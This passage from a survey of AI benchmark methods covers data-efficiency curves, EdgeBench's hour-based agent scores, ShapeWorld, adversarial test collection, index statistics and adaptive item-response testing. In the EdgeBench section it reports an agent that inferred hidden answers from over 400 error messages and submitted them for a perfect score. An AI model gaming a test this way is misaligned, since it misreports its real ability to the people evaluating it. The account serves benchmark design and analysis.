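Measuring how much data a model needs doesn't have to take much computation. Whitney and colleagues could draw a full set of curves in about two minutes on one GPU because they retrained only the small predictors. BabyAI took a lot of computation because the whole agent had to learn from scratch at every dataset size. Whitney and colleagues accept that the ordinary score may be the right measure for someone who will only ever have one dataset of a fixed size.

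### When models arrive with different amounts of earlier data

Measuring how much data a model needs works best when the researcher controls all of the model's training data. A language model that needs only ten examples of a task may learn quickly, or its pretraining data may have included thousands of similar examples.

Linzen (2020) showed in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that models compared on the same benchmark had trained on very different amounts of text. By Linzen's estimates, BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and T5 on about 130 billion a year later. T5 beat BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE, although the two differed mainly in scale. A person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A leaderboard that ignores the amount of training data puts a model that learns well from tens of millions of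 words at a disadvantage, and may steer research towards designs that work only with enormous amounts of text.

Linzen proposes making the pretraining text part of the benchmark. Every model would learn from the same moderately sized collection, with separate leaderboards for smaller and smaller parts of it. Together, the results would give a learning curve for pretraining. One objection is that children also see and touch the things people talk about, so comparing word counts alone is unfair. Linzen doubts that such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, and suggests testing this by training models on language together with images. The plan can compare designs that researchers train for the purpose, but it can't rank finished commercial models whose developers chose their own data.

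Linzen also argues that researchers should not fine-tune models on the benchmark, because training and test questions from the same source share accidental patterns. In one kind of dataset, crowdworkers had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one, and they often inserted "not". Models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw that word, which worked on the test but not elsewhere. Linzen proposes that models learn the task format from a separate dataset, preferably from few examples, and that the benchmark contain only test questions.

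In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend the Max Planck Institute's proposal to fine-tune every model on the same data before testing it. They tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuning runs. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set.

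They then checked how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.51 to 0.74. If there are no ties, that means agreement on about 87% of model pairs instead of 75%. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2-7B ranked 40th as released, behind a version of the much older GPT-2, and 10th after fine-tuning.

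These results somewhat weaken Linzen's objection. If fine-tuning mainly taught models the quirks of each dataset, we might expect rankings on different datasets to become less alike, but they became more alike. However, some models could be better than others at learning the quirks of any dataset, and the rankings would then agree because of that skill rather than the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure.

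Better agreement also doesn't guarantee that the method tells models apart better. Training on fifty thousand examples may put many models on the flat part of their learning curves. Applying the method at several training set sizes would show where that happens, but would take several times as much computation.

Zhang and colleagues also mention other practical limits: many newer benchmarks have no training data, some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily, and the experiment left out models with more than 14 billion parameters to save computing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets around the lack of training data by preparing each model with reinforcement learning at test time. This also brought the rankings on maths benchmarks into closer agreement.

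### Measuring hours of practice

For agents, researchers can also measure learning during the test. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project, gave agents 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work, optimisation and games. One task is to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. The agent works for 12 hours and can submit its work to a separate judging program, which returns scores or error messages but keeps the test cases hidden. The learning curve plots the best score so far against hours instead of examples.

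Individual runs are jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely follow

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. When $\beta = 1$, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks exactly like the error in the two-model example, with $t_{\text{mid}}$ in the place of $k$.

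| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Reading across the rows shows how long each model needs to reach a given score. Opus 4.8 finished only 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5, but it reached GPT-5.5's 12-hour score in little more than six hours. It matched GPT-5.4's final score in just over two hours.

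However, much of Opus 4.8's lead may come from its settings. Its context window held up to a million tokens (pieces of text), while GPT-5.5's held 256,000. Zhu and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window on 42 of the tasks, and its score after 12 hours was 4.4 points lower, a drop larger than its lead over GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark. The models also ran inside different agent programs, and GPT-5.4 had more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Hours of interaction are therefore a rougher unit than training examples, since a model can do more in each hour on a faster or more reliable service.

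Zhu and colleagues tested whether an agent's score rises with time only because it gets more chances to be lucky. On 17 tasks, they compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the shorter runs scored 36.1, so the agent did use what it had learned earlier.

Unequal pretraining is harder to deal with. Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. On this measure, GPT-5.5 learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which was released seven months earlier. Across the leading models, learning speed doubled roughly every three months. Similar first attempts make the comparison fairer but don't prove that the models started with equal knowledge. Knowledge of gravitational-wave physics, for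 instance, may help only after the agent has a working program to apply it to.

Extrapolating from the smooth curves is risky. In 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, the formula still fitted well, but three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as closely and can give different ceilings. Zhu and colleagues caution that $S_{\max}$ is not necessarily an absolute limit.

Long runs with feedback also give agents time to work out the hidden answers without solving the task. While developing a fluid-flow prediction task, the researchers found that an agent had used more than 400 submissions to infer the answers from its reported errors. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score, while the best real solution scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks where this happened and limited how often agents could submit. The method is also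 slow, because three 12-hour runs on each of 134 tasks take 4,824 hours of agent time for every model tested.

Which system scores higher can depend on how much time the benchmark allows, just as it can depend on the amount of training data. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used 49 EdgeBench tasks to compare a single agent with small organisations in which one agent hires others. The single agent led for roughly the first 25 minutes, while the organisations were still hiring and planning. Organisations with two and four hired agents then overtook it, finishing at 0.192 and 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the single agent. These final differences are small, so the time of the crossover is only approximate.

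A design that is cheaper to run fixes the amount of practice and scores only what comes after it. Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times in a row. It tells them that only the last two games count and that they can use the first eight to experiment and take notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. A model that already plays well can get a high final score without learning anything, so improvement from the first games to the last is better evidence of learning.

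## Generating harder questions and replacing old tests

Measuring how much data or practice a model needs takes many training runs or long sessions, and unequal pretraining can make the comparison unfair. Most benchmark designers change the questions instead. ReaSCAN separated models that had tied on gSCAN, and Ref-L4 and Ref-Adv separated models that had tied on RefCOCO, but each required researchers to build a new dataset. If a program generates the questions, researchers can make them harder by changing a setting.

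### ShapeWorld, a generator with settings

In *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) propose treating a dataset as a generator that can produce unlimited examples. They also want test examples that deliberately differ from training examples, and a separate score for each skill, as in bAbI. They see this as a way to supplement tests on real photographs, not replace them. Their generator, ShapeWorld, draws small pictures of coloured shapes and writes a caption for each. The model has to say whether the caption is true, so guessing scores 50%.

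Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, lists the steps with an example:

1. Choose the general settings, here a black picture of 64 by 64 pixels with five objects.
2. Place the objects one at a time, with random shapes, colours, sizes and positions. Reject any combination reserved for the test, such as a red square, and any object that overlaps another too much.
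3. Draw the picture and keep an exact list of its contents. The example contains two yellow crosses, a red cross, a yellow pentagon and a red circle.
4. Pick a sentence pattern and fill it with something true of the list, in this case that a circle is a red circle. Skip borderline cases.
5. If the caption is supposed to be false, change one detail (here, red becomes yellow) and check that the result is definitely false.
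6. Turn the result into English with a computer grammar. The output is the picture, the caption "A circle is a yellow circle" and the label "false".

Kuhnle used ShapeWorld to compare four designs for answering questions about pictures. Three of them (stacked attention, the Relation Network and FiLM) also appeared in the CLEVR comparisons. The fourth, the "multimodal core", resembles the Relation Network but processes one position in the picture at a time instead of pairs of positions. Most of these designs had scored close to the top on CLEVR in earlier papers. Kuhnle gave all four the same components for processing the picture and the sentence, so they differed only in how they combined the two. Each type of caption had its own 500,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples.

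| Caption type | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "There is a red square" | all four about 97% |
| Two objects | "A square exists besides a green shape" | all four about 87% |
| Two statements joined by a logical word | "There is a square or a circle is green" | all four 73–74% |
| Same or different | "A square is the same colour as a circle" | Relation Network 91%, the others 72–76% |
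| Comparing positions | "The left square is red" | Relation Network and FiLM 97%, multimodal core 78% |

With 10,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at most half a point, so the large gaps in the last two rows are not due to the choice of questions. Averaging the scores across question types would hide most of these gaps. If a benchmark mixed the five types equally, the Relation Network's lead of 15 to 19 points over FiLM on "same or different" would shrink to 3 or 4 points overall.

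Separate scores also helped Kuhnle find the cause of one gap. The Relation Network and FiLM were the only two designs that received the coordinates of each position in the picture as extra input. When Kuhnle gave the multimodal core the same coordinates, it caught up with the Relation Network on captions about position. Without them, the Relation Network did much worse, while FiLM did equally well. The Relation Network's mechanism for comparing pairs therefore did not help with these captions, although its designers had built it for relations. Most models trained on ShapeWorld in two to three hours, compared with about a day for the same number of steps on CLEVR.

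Scoring each type separately explains only part of the spread. On CLEVR, Kuhnle's four models scored between 83% and 88% when a pretrained network processed the pictures first, but between 68% and 84% when they learned from the raw pictures, as they did on ShapeWorld. Scores also depend on training settings and the version of the generator. FiLM was nearly perfect on captions with words like "most" when it used its original settings and an older version of ShapeWorld, but in this comparison it got about 84% on captions with fractions. Kuhnle advises comparing scores only within one experiment.

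### Holding out combinations

A generator can also leave certain combinations out of the training set, as in gSCAN. When Kuhnle left out six combinations of shape and colour, FiLM scored 99% on familiar combinations and 85% on a test set that included the new ones. With ten or more left out, the test score was 79%.

On captions that named a held-out combination, all the models were right only 28–30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The training data probably led them to answer "false". No training picture contained a red square, but a false caption could mention one, so the words "red square" always went with the answer "false" in training. Kuhnle found that even a model that saw only the captions had learned this rule. A low score on a held-out split can therefore result from a quirk of the training set, as with the nested commands in ReaSCAN.

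Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, turned the method into a scale of difficulty. A network looks at a picture and has to name several attributes, such as shape, size and colour, and an answer counts only if every attribute is right. A setting called $c$ determines how much each test picture is guaranteed to have in common with some training picture. With three attributes, and small blue cubes in the test set, it works like this:

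- At $c = 2$, the training set has no small blue cubes, but it does have small cubes, blue cubes and other small blue objects.
- At $c = 1$, it has small objects, blue objects and cubes, but never two of these properties together.
- At $c = 0$, it has no small objects, no blue objects and no cubes.

The researchers trained more than 5,000 models on six sets of pictures. They used the same amount of training data at every setting, so the amount of data does not explain the differences in accuracy. The table shows accuracy on pictures from CLEVR, which here have four attributes. The first model has a separate network, based on ResNet-18, for each attribute.

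| Model | Familiar combinations | New, c = 3 | New, c = 2 | New, c = 1 | New, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 100% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 54.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 78.6% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 88.0% | 49.9% | 25.9% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 71.7% | 45.5% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Swin-Base | 99.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on photographs | 100% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% | 0% |

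The six models would look equally good on an ordinary test with familiar combinations, but at $c = 1$ their scores are spread over 50 points. The separate networks score more than twice as high as ResNet-18, so the split reveals the benefit of a design choice that the ordinary test would not show.

The ranking depends on the setting. DenseNet-121 is 9 points ahead of ResNet-152 at $c = 3$ and 13 points behind at $c = 1$, and both gaps are more than 2.5 standard errors. The setting also doesn't always predict difficulty. On photographs of a robot arm holding objects, DenseNet-121 scored 97% at $c = 3$ but only 68% at $c = 4$, even though $c = 4$ should have been easier.

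At $c = 0$, the models scored zero on all six sets of pictures (one scored 0.01%). A network that has never seen the label "cube" cannot learn when to use it, so this setting does not help compare such models. At $c = 4$, 14 of 18 models scored 100% on new combinations in Shapes3D, a simpler set of pictures. A designer has to try several settings to find one in between that separates the models, and will have to search again when models improve.

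Scores on new combinations also vary a lot between training runs. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs. ResNet-50, which is not in the table, averaged 34.1% on CLEVR at $c = 1$ with a standard error of 9.3 points, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 16 points. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, DenseNet-121 averaged 56.1% with a standard error of 13.5 points. Confirming ResNet-152's measured 5-point lead over ResNet-50 on CLEVR with 80% power would take about 80 training runs of each model. More test pictures would not help, because the noise comes from training.

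Some runs failed altogether. On a set of puzzle pictures, ConvNeXt-Small averaged 33% at $c = 2$ on its own training data, apparently because one run succeeded and two learned nothing. Its score of 2.7% on new combinations is therefore weak evidence of whether it can combine attributes.

### Collecting questions that models get wrong

Generators work for shapes and grids, but nobody has a program that can write good questions about every subject. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) has people search for a model's mistakes instead. In one task, the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A worker gets a passage and one of these labels, then tries to write a statement that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. The model answers immediately, so the worker can try again if it was right. Other people then check the examples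 it got wrong. The resulting dataset is used to test models and to train a stronger one, which becomes the target of the next round. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later let people set up a new task of this kind with a short configuration file.

The first three rounds of the passage task come from an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Models that scored above 90% on two ordinary datasets for the same task did not score above 50% on the second and third rounds, where random guessing would score about 33%.

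Writing questions that models get wrong takes more attempts as the models improve. In the later ANLI rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified model mistake, so a test of 1,000 such questions would take more than 10,000 attempts. Kiela and colleagues expect trained linguists to do better than crowdworkers, at least for a while.

A common objection is that such a test is tuned to the weaknesses of the model people were trying to fool. Suppose models A and B both answer 80% of all questions correctly, and B also gets wrong half of the questions that A gets wrong. On a test made only of questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall.

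Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They mostly used an automatic method that filters an existing dataset using one chosen model, the adversary. The method trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They used each of the 18 models as the adversary in turn and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

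Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, one of the four datasets. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, partly because chance has a large effect on rankings when scores are so close to guessing. A model usually fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained network, and never rose. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers.

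Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in questions written by people. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in ANLI's second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds. Most other models scored at chance, so the rounds could not rank them either.

Kiela and colleagues respond by using more than one target model. In the fourth round of the passage task, workers try to fool two models with different designs, which should keep the questions from fitting either one too closely. Phang and colleagues' results also partly support the method. The questions were harder for every model, not just the target, and stronger models still did relatively better on the human-written sets. But only two of the target models for those sets were among the 18 models they tested, so the evidence about human-written questions is limited.

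The objection is strongest when the target model, or a closely related one, appears in the ranking. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. They note that using several adversaries might reduce the bias in an automatic filter, but the filter would still favour disputed questions. To deal with those questions, a benchmark needs human checks like Dynabench's or a score that accounts for the disagreement.

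### Replacement leads back to small tests

Replacing questions regularly makes models less likely to have seen the answers, but it does not necessarily help tell them apart, as the nearly equal top scores on LiveBench show. Test organisers therefore often switch to harder tests, which tend to be smaller.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. It launched version 4 in January 2026 and version 5 on 27 October. For version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. It upgraded AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, by removing saturated and publicly available questions, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones.

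The company's retired benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The next table lists the nine benchmarks in version 5, with sizes and weights from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The last column gives the standard error of a 50% score from a single run, $50/\sqrt{n}$ points.

| Benchmark | Questions (n) | Weight in the index | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
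| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% | 0.9 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 4.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 5.0 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 7.9 |

HLE-Diamond is a shortened and cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam. Terminal-Bench-Science contains scientific research tasks, and CritPt contains research-level physics problems. Tasks like these take experts a long time to write and are expensive to run. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost about $10 per task on the index.

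The top three models on the index were Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The standard error of a single run of the physics problems is more than twice the three-point gap between first and third place.

The physics subset also shows that removing easy problems can widen the gap between two models' scores without making the test much better at identifying the stronger one. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also solve the 30 easy problems, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. Removing those problems therefore widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but the standard error grows almost as much proportionally, because the models still disagree on the same few problems. The shorter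 test is still cheaper to run.

### How much averaging helps

Chance may favour a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another, so some of the errors cancel in an average. If the errors are independent and benchmark $i$ has weight $w_i$, the standard error of the average is

$$SE_{\text{index}} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,SE_i^2}$$

For nine equally weighted benchmarks of the same size, this would be a third of the error of each one. With the sizes and weights in the table, it comes to about 1.7 points. (This treats every result as a share of right answers, although AA-Briefcase actually uses a rating based on comparisons between models.)

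The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so even first place's 3-point lead over third is only 1.2 standard errors. The real uncertainty is smaller because all models answer the same questions and five of the nine benchmarks run each question three or five times. If this halved the error, the 3-point lead would probably be real, but Opus 5.5's 1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would still be less than one standard error.

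Adding questions reduces the index's error most when they go to small benchmarks with large weights in the index. Making HLE-Diamond ten times larger would leave the error at 1.7 points, while adding 70 tasks to Terminal-Bench-Science would lower it to 1.6.

Averaging also doesn't determine how much each skill should count. Six models each came first on at least one of the nine benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although its overall score was only 46. The order at the top therefore depends partly on the weights Artificial Analysis chose, and a smaller standard error would not change that.

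### Comparing scores from before and after a change

The best open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download, or soon will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind in version 5. The benchmarks changed between the two versions, so plotting both gaps on one chart could make it look as if open-weight models had suddenly fallen further behind.

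Part of the increase comes from version 5 spreading scores further apart. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.1 Sol at several effort settings, which control how long it thinks, and the range between its lowest and highest scores grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the range grew from 20 points to 29. Each range comes from a single model, so the change of benchmarks must account for most of the growth. But the ranges grew by factors of 2 and about 1.5, while the open-weight gap became four times as wide, so no single conversion factor would make the old and new scores comparable.

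The rest of the open-weight gap may come from the new mix of skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index. The remaining gap could also come from the use of private tests. Benchmarks with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers can't tune their models to those directly. However, the survey of 60 benchmarks found no reliable benefit from keeping tests private.

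A generator avoids some of this problem because its user can save the old settings and produce more questions like the old ones for new models. With other tests, the organisers have to run some of the same models on both versions. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience and found that scores on the new version were 2 points lower on average, so the two are roughly comparable. It also kept four benchmarks unchanged, but they have only 35% of the weight in version 5. For comparisons over longer periods, the company launched a Progress Index, which places models from different dates on one continuous scale.

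## Choosing questions to suit the model and putting scores on one scale

Researchers have to estimate how hard each test is before they can put models from different dates on one scale, as the Progress Index does. By estimating the difficulty of individual questions in the same way, they can keep using a test that organisers would otherwise retire. Some of MMLU's questions, for instance, may still separate strong models even when the average score no longer does.

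### Deleting questions that separate nobody

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used seven leading open models to decide which questions to delete. A question counts as easy if all seven answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. It counts as probably leaked if all seven pick the right answer, again with more than 80% confidence, when they see only the answer options. This check can't distinguish a leaked question from one whose options give the answer away. The filter also groups questions with very similar wording and deletes half of each group at random.

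| Test | Questions before | Easy | Probably leaked | Near-duplicates | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 64.4% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 1,097 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 35.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 8,000 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 27.6% | 0% | 8.9% | 802 |

The categories overlap. A random tenth of the easy questions is kept in case a future model can't answer them. 7.6% of MMLU's questions were also removed beforehand, including a set on moral scenarios that was unlike the rest of the test.

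Filtering hardly changed the order of eleven models. On MMLU, the order stayed the same. On ARC, two models tied for second place and the bottom two swapped. On CommonsenseQA, one neighbouring pair swapped, and the model now ahead leads the other by 0.1 points, or about one question. Gupta and colleagues also report that the filtered tests agree better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes.

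Filtering did widen the gaps between scores. On ARC, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led Google's Gemma 2 27B by 1.4 points before filtering and by 4.2 afterwards. But that lead was about 49 of 3,530 questions before and about 46 of 1,097 after. Both models were among the seven, so both had answered every "easy" question correctly. Deleting those questions removed no disagreements between them, and the evidence that Qwen2 is better stayed about the same. The shorter test takes less compute to run, and its scores look more spread out.

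For weaker models, the filter does destroy evidence. Qwen2-72B's lead over the much smaller Llama 3 8B shrank from about 198 questions to 120. Llama 3 8B was not one of the seven, and it had probably missed some of the questions they found easy. (Deleting near-duplicates will have caused part of the loss.)

### A small copy of a saturated test

The goal of compression is to predict a model's full score from a small subset of the questions. tinyBenchmarks (2024) selects 100 questions per benchmark by grouping similar ones. metabench (2025) keeps the most informative questions, about 143 per benchmark on average.

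Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models' ranks on such a subset of one benchmark predict their ranks on another benchmark for the same ability, using pairs such as ARC and MMLU. The two ranks differed by 9.8 places on average for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for metabench, compared with 16.9 for the ordinary score on 100 random questions.

They also tested saved versions of models from successive points in training, and divided the total up-and-down movement of each score by its net change. A score that rises steadily gets a value close to 1. The value was 17.9 for metabench, 19.8 for random questions and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, so the tinyBenchmarks score was the least reliable guide to whether a model was still improving.

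A subset of questions that exactly predicts scores on a saturated test cannot separate models any better than the full test does. On the full ARC, Qwen2-72B scored 93.9% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.4%, so such a subset would show the same half-point gap. If each prediction were typically off by one point, with independent errors, the gap would have a standard error of 1.4 points, almost three times its size.

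Converting the score into an estimate of ability does not necessarily help either. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which every question has the same discrimination. The most likely ability $\theta$ is then the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number:

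$$\sum_j P_j(\theta) = \text{number of right answers}$$

Here $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance of answering question $j$ correctly. The left side always rises with $\theta$, so a model with more right answers gets a higher ability, and two models with equal scores on the same questions stay tied. Truong and colleagues also found in practice that ranking models by ability gave the same order as ranking them by the number of right answers.

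The two-parameter version weights each right answer by the question's discrimination $a_j$. It can break a tie if one model did better on the more revealing questions:

$$\sum_j a_j P_j(\theta) = \sum_{j\ \text{right}} a_j$$

### Adaptive testing, step by step

Hofmann and colleagues go further and choose the questions separately for each model. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, borrows from computerised school exams:

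1. Use the results of many earlier models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Give the new model a first question, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far, together with a starting assumption about how abilities are spread.
4. Find the unused question that carries the most information at that ability. If all questions discriminate equally well, it is the one the model has closest to a 50% chance of answering.
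5. Ask it, update the estimate and repeat, until the model has answered a set number of questions or the standard error is small enough.
6. Report the estimated ability. The share of right answers would mean little, because stronger models get harder questions.

Suppose every question has a discrimination of 1, the pool covers every difficulty, and abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A model that correctly answers a first question of difficulty 0 gets an ability estimate of 0.40. Its next question has a difficulty of 0.40, and a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74. If it then fails a question of difficulty 0.74, the estimate falls to 0.45. The steps get smaller as the model answers more questions.

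The experiments tested six language models on six benchmarks, with each model saved at 61 to 94 points during training. The table compares adaptive testing with the ordinary score on random questions. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Questions per benchmark | Rank difference, random | Rank difference, adaptive | Movement, random | Movement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
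| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions did better than 500 random ones on both measures. To find out why, Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability from random questions. With 100 random questions, estimating ability reduced the rank difference from 16.9 to 10.6 but the movement only from 19.8 to 17.8. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore comes from better scoring, while most of the improvement in stability comes from choosing the questions adaptively.

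Adaptive testing also revealed differences that the average score hid. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising. The pool still contained questions hard enough to register the improvement, but random sampling mixed them with many that the model could already answer. This is good evidence that adaptive testing can delay saturation, although it comes from a fairly small model whose ability was still within the range of the models used to set the difficulties.

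Mislabelled questions had little effect on the adaptive method, which rarely picks them because they often do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

The number of questions needed changed as the model improved. Hofmann and colleagues stopped each HellaSwag test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A model needed about 20 questions to reach that point early in training and more than 80 midway through.

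Adaptive testing has a drawback when two models are close in ability, because it doesn't compare them on the same questions. The comparison then relies on estimates of question difficulty, and an error in those estimates can favour one model.

Researchers have since applied the method to safety tests, which measure, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* uses the same loop. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that about ten adaptive questions were enough for several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

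Ten questions can give a rough estimate of a model's ability, but they can't reliably tell apart two models of similar ability. If each question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that exactly matches the model's ability, the estimate still has a standard error of 0.63, which is larger than the 0.5 gap between the two models in the earlier example.

### Joining tests through the models they share

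Difficulty estimates also allow comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88%. On a harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%. In the item-response formula with a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 88% corresponds to a gain of 2 units of ability, so B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B, which puts C 4 units above A. By the same formula, C would score about 98% on the easy test and A about 12% on the hard one.

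The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies an item-response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula gives a model's expected score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

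The slope determines how finely a benchmark separates models and how soon it saturates. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models in that range better, but a model needs to gain only about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

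According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, its index still includes MMLU, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag alongside newer tests such as FrontierCode. The old tests can still place weak models on the scale, and models with middling scores on both old and new tests link the two sets of tests.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, link models without estimating difficulty. They pool questions from many benchmarks and turn the results on each question into a ranking of the models that answered it. Right-or-wrong answers, numerical scores and human preferences can then all go into the same calculation. Each model has a strength $\gamma$, and the chance that three models finish a question in the order A, B, C is

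$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B+\gamma_C} \times \frac{\gamma_B}{\gamma_B+\gamma_C}$$

If three models have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability that they rank in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. The computer searches for the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely. A user can also ask for a ranking on one subject, such as immunology, and the system retrieves the matching questions.

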